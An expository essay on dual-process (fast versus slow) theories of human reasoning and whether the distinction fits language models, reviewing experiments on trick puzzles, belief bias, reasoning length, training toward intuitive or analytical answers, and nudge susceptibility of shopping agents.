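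Practice during the experiment matters too. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, such as one about 340 cats and dogs with 300 more dogs than cats. Each person again gave a quick answer and then a considered one.

- 38 people were wrong on nearly all of the problems, both at first and after thinking.
- 10 started out wrong but worked out the solution, always before the 20th problem.
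- 14 gave the right final answer from the first problem onwards.

Only 5 of those 14 gave correct answers immediately from the start. The other 9 first corrected a wrong answer, then soon got later problems right immediately. An average over many problems would hide this, because one successful correction can lead to dozens of correct initial answers. These 9 may have learned a shortcut, such as halving the tempting answer, but they still had to recognise when to use it.

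So some of the quick, correct answers in these experiments depend on deliberation a few minutes earlier. Others may depend on years of schooling. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer but only at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. This weakens the argument from intelligence scores, since more able people seem to do better mainly because they have better intuitions.

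These results count against the claim that a correct answer to these problems usually requires overriding an intuition. They don't show that there is only one type of process, since Evans and Stanovich already allow practised skills to become Type 1.

### De Neys's revised account

De Neys argues that the older theories also have a logical problem. If deliberation starts when an intuition conflicts with the deliberate answer, the person must already have deliberated to produce that answer. His solution is that intuition can supply both answers, and that a conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation. If the intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

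U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation begins when U reaches a threshold and stops when it falls below it. Here are invented strengths for three people solving the bat-and-ball problem, with a threshold of 0.7:

| | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Answers 10 cents at once |
| Person 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
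| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Answers 5 cents at once |

If person 2 checks the total and the strength of "10 cents" drops to 0.1, U falls to 0.6 and they answer 5 cents. But deliberation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because they might instead find a reason to keep "10 cents".

De Neys calls this a working model and says that there is little direct evidence for its claim that correct intuitions come from practice. The formula for uncertainty, U, is also provisional. It gives two very weak intuitions of equal strength the same uncertainty as two very strong ones, so he suggests multiplying it by the two strengths, I₁ × I₂. But the new formula gives U = 0 when a person has no intuition at all, so they never start deliberating. The original gives U = 1 in that case, and the person deliberates, as they should.

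De Neys's model doesn't settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or degree, and he says his argument applies either way. Dunn (2023), in a reply, sees little reason to keep the distinction and would treat reasoning as a decision that combines several cues. Existing models of decision-making could then supply the details that De Neys leaves out. In one kind of model, evidence for each answer builds up separately until one answer reaches a threshold. But Purcell (2025) builds features of dual-process theories into such models, so using them doesn't require assuming a single type of process.

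Feiman (2023) argues in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that when two processes interfere with each other in an experiment, the result is little evidence of what either could do alone. Someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may be able to solve the equation when there is no tempting wrong answer.

An analogy with human thinking is therefore better supported if it contrasts types of processing rather than two separate systems. The most useful distinction to borrow is whether a process runs by itself or needs limited working memory. Speed and correctness are poor substitutes for that test, because quick answers can be right and slow ones can be wrong.

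## Does the distinction between fast and slow thinking fit language models?

The distinction fairly describes two ways to get an answer from a language model, but there is little evidence that it describes two separate parts within a model. People who apply it to models usually compare direct answers to fast thinking and a written chain of thought to slow thinking. In *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class ordinary models such as GPT-4o as fast and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as slow.

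In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Ron Sun compares language models only to human intuition and leaves deliberate thinking to a separate program that follows symbolic rules. The program would send prompts to the model and convert its replies into symbols. On this view, a chain of thought presumably still counts as intuition, because the same network produces it.

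Evans and Stanovich define slow thinking by its dependence on working memory, and a chain of thought functions much like working memory for a model. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski compare a model using a chain of thought to a person working through a problem in a notebook (*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, 2023). They also argue that a model can't deliberate before it writes, so a direct answer must come from something like fast thinking.

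### Trick questions

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how many days it took to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30, but the correct answer is 59.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
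|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting ones people often give. The tempting mistakes appeared as models improved, then almost disappeared with ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out some working, which fits the analogy. But when the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, it still got 88% right, down from 95%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. So most of the improvement was in the direct answers. Written working also didn't guarantee correct answers. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it made many new mistakes.

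GPT-3's direct answers to puzzles of the bat-and-ball type also improved with practice, from 0% to 78% correct when the prompt included 30 solved examples. The model may have learned to halve the tempting answer, as some of Raoelison and De Neys's participants may have done.

The ChatGPT models may have had similar practice during training. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, object that the 150 puzzles are variations on three well-known ones, and that GPT-4o can describe both the bat-and-ball problem and what psychologists use it for. The objection is weaker for a second test, which has 50 more varied questions that each contain a false assumption. The classic example of such a question asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who built the Ark. GPT-3 answered 18% of the 50 questions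 correctly, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88%.

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the wrong answers that models of that period gave to classic puzzles were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

### Beliefs that interfere with logic

Belief bias was part of the original evidence for two systems in people. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models tended to accept a syllogism with a believable conclusion whether or not it was valid. People and most of the models were more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. The models were also more confident about arguments that people judged quickly,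 even after the researchers controlled for believability and accuracy. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found the same bias in other kinds of inference, and adds that researchers still know little about the mechanism.

Models resembled people less closely on Wason's card puzzle. Large models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of this difference may come from scoring, because the models' mistakes looked more human in some cases without a statistical correction to the answer probabilities. With a chain-of-thought prompt, a strong model could go from a heavy bias towards familiar content to fairly high accuracy on abstract rules.

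Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a single network can produce both biased and logical answers without the separate symbolic system that people like Sun want to add. This is a good reply to Sun, but it doesn't show that the network has no separate subsystems, because the experiment didn't include interventions on the models' activations.

### Does the length of a model's reasoning match human effort?

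Slow thinking takes people more time and models more tokens. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that a reasoning model wrote more on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average within each of seven tasks and 0.97 across the tasks. Within a task, then, the length of the model's output accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The correlation across tasks is calculated from only seven averages, one for each task.

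According to Hu and Wang, critics pointed to long chains of thought for sums like 2 + 2, and argued that the written steps may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Dujmović (2026) added that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only a similarity in how much effort different problems demand, not a shared mechanism. In the McGovern Institute's account of their study, they also note that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

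Hu and Wang ran their own test on two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the reasoning effort set to low, medium or high. The correlations with human times barely changed, but this was a weak test because the settings also barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic and had only modest effects on other tasks. The effect of carrying a digit is more informative. Carrying reliably slowed people down when sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's chains of thought followed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing at length wouldn't produce.

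People also spend time reading, which can inflate the correlation. Arthur (2026) adjusted for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In the study, 120 people and several models read the beginning and end of short stories and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. After the adjustment, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) was not statistically significant. People and models tended to fail on the same stories. On average, people answered 82.5% correctly on stories DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on stories it got wrong.

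All of this shows that some problems are harder than others for both people and models. A single process that runs longer on harder problems would produce the same correlations, so these correlations are better evidence for a scale of effort than for two types of thinking. The usual labels don't fit well either. Of Hu and Wang's six tasks, the models wrote the most on the one they label intuitive reasoning, which asks about causes in short stories, and the least on arithmetic.

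### Training a model towards fast or slow answers

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to produce the two kinds of thinking by training. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and an analytical answer. In the intuitive answer to a question about booking travel, the speaker compares every offer with the first one. In the analytical answer, the speaker avoids doing so and looks at more offers. The researchers then trained two small models to prefer one kind of answer or the other. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one of their two training methods:

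| Test | Trained on intuitive answers | Original model | Trained on analytical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

There is a trade-off, but it is uneven. Intuitive training raised scores on the commonsense tests by at most 1.4 points, while analytical training lowered the StrategyQA score by 6.7 points with this training method but only 0.2 with the other.

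The researchers also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, and average accuracy changed gradually with the mixture. They interpret this as a smooth transition between two ends of a spectrum, but models that switch between two distinct ways of answering could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model trained on an even mixture answered half of the SingleEq questions as the intuitive model would and the other half as the analytical model would. It would score about 85.8%, midway between those models' scores of 77.2% and 94.4%, although none of its answers would be intermediate. Distinguishing the two explanations would require examining individual answers.

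It's also unclear in what sense the intuitive answers are fast. Ziabari and colleagues adjusted the training answers so that both kinds averaged about 83 tokens, so a model would need about as much computation to write either. The answers differed in content and tone. After training, the analytical models used more words such as "might" and "possibly", and the intuitive models committed to an answer sooner on commonsense questions. The intuitive models also wrote less, although they hadn't been trained to skip steps.

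### Do fast and slow prompts reveal two phases or define them?

Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, use the analogy as a measuring tool. They assume that a model first retrieves knowledge and then adjusts its answer by reasoning. To separate these phases, they had 15 models answer multiple-choice exam questions with a prompt for an immediate answer and with a prompt for a chain of thought. They then defined

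knowledge = accuracy with the fast prompt
reasoning = accuracy with the slow prompt − accuracy with the fast prompt

The reasoning score is the share of answers that the slow prompt corrects minus the share that it spoils. Qwen 7B, for example, got 67.8% of the questions right and 32.2% wrong with the fast prompt. The slow prompt corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 11.4% of its right ones, so the gain was

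0.365 × 32.2 − 0.114 × 67.8 ≈ 11.8 − 7.7 ≈ 4 points

The two phases here come from the definitions, which count any reasoning that a model does in its layers before a direct answer as knowledge. By the same rule, ChatGPT-4's 88% on the trick puzzles would be knowledge, and only the 7 points it gained from writing out its working would be reasoning. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model starts from its fast answer when it writes a chain of thought. Nearly 20% of Qwen 7B's answers changed between right and wrong, but some answers change between any two prompts. Comparing two differently worded fast prompts would show how many of these changes have nothing to do with reasoning.

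Yang, Gao and Wu also compared the activations under the two prompts in two models. The activations were similar in the early layers and diverged in the later ones. The researchers conclude that knowledge resides mainly in early layers and reasoning in later ones. But the later layers prepare the next token, which differs between the prompts. It is probably an answer letter in one case and the start of an explanation in the other. We would therefore expect the activations to diverge there even if the model used the same machinery for both prompts.

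### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Whatever the two prompts measure, the comparison is useful for finding out where a chain of thought helps. These are the average changes in accuracy across the 15 models:

| Subject | Change with the slow prompt |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 points |
| Physics | +11.5 points |
| Chemistry | +8.6 points |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 points |
| Law | −0.9 points |
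| History | −1.4 points |
| Political science | −3.0 points |

In political science, ten of the 15 models did worse with a chain of thought. The largest loss was 12.4 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the 32-billion-parameter version gained half a point. Larger models can still do worse, however, as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 6.8 points. Yang, Gao and Wu suggest that reasoning can't supply a missing fact but gives the model more chances to make an error.

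If the analogy with people went deeper, written reasoning should hurt models on the same tasks where deliberation hurts people. Yang, Gao and Wu cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who report losses on such tasks. Exam questions about politics are not an obvious example, because someone who doesn't know a fact gains little from thinking longer, but there's no particular reason they should do worse.

A long chain of thought can also be unnecessary without being harmful. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a test in which a reasoning model skipped its thinking stage and made several attempts at each proof, which software could check. The model solved 36.4% of one set of problems this way, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full thinking, and used about a quarter of the tokens. It still had to write out proofs, so this method isn't clearly fast or slow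 thinking.

### Nudging agents that shop

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used dual-process theory to predict how nudges affect agents, which are models that operate software for a user. A nudge is a change in how a shop or form presents options that is meant to influence the choice. Some nudges, such as preselecting a product, supposedly work automatically, while others, such as showing that customers liked it, supposedly work because people think about them. If a model's reasoning setting acts like slow thinking, raising it should make preselecting a product less effective and showing that customers liked it more effective.

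The researchers had 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each choose six groceries from a simulated online shop. Each choice was between two products, and the researchers varied which one they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudges would choose the promoted product half the time.

| Nudge | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
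|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions were correct on average, though not for every model. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time instead of 84%, so the nudge no longer worked. The increase for customer ratings came mostly from the smaller models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also reports that more reasoning can make the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, but with a preselected option, GPT-5's low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal one.

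These results don't require two types of thinking. A high customer rating is a reason to buy a product and preselection isn't, so a single process that weighs reasons more carefully would change both figures in the observed directions. Ratings also influenced the agents' choices very strongly with reasoning off, more than preselection did, which counts against the idea that their effect depends on slow thinking. However, the agents may have written brief reasons for their actions even then. Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns what the agents do and not how they compute it, and the evidence supports a parallel of that kind.

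### Where the analogy breaks down

A model produces each token of a chain of thought with the same weights and layers as a direct answer, so its slow thinking consists of many fast steps. It could still use different neurons for the two, but the behavioural experiments on fast and slow answers didn't test for this. Hong and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes recall from reasoning, but the difference seemed to be one of degree rather than a switch between two modes.

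With a language model, a user or developer also often chooses between the two modes through a prompt or a setting, as Halimeh and colleagues point out. In De Neys's account of human thinking, by contrast, a conflict between a person's own intuitions triggers deliberation. This difference is only partial, since reasoning models write more about harder problems without being told to. Hu and Wang suggest that the effort setting mostly limits the length of the reasoning, and that models learn in training how to divide it between problems.

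The biggest problem with using the fast/slow distinction to look for separate reasoning abilities is that logical, social and physical reasoning can each be fast or slow. Han and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for formal, social and physical reasoning, but all 46 of their tasks called for direct answers, so these groups are divisions within what the analogy calls fast thinking. A model can also write a chain of thought about a syllogism, a friend's motives or a rubber duck in a bath. If it has a separate part for each kind of reasoning, that part could contribute to both direct answers and written reasoning, so the labels "fast" and "slow" wouldn't identify it.
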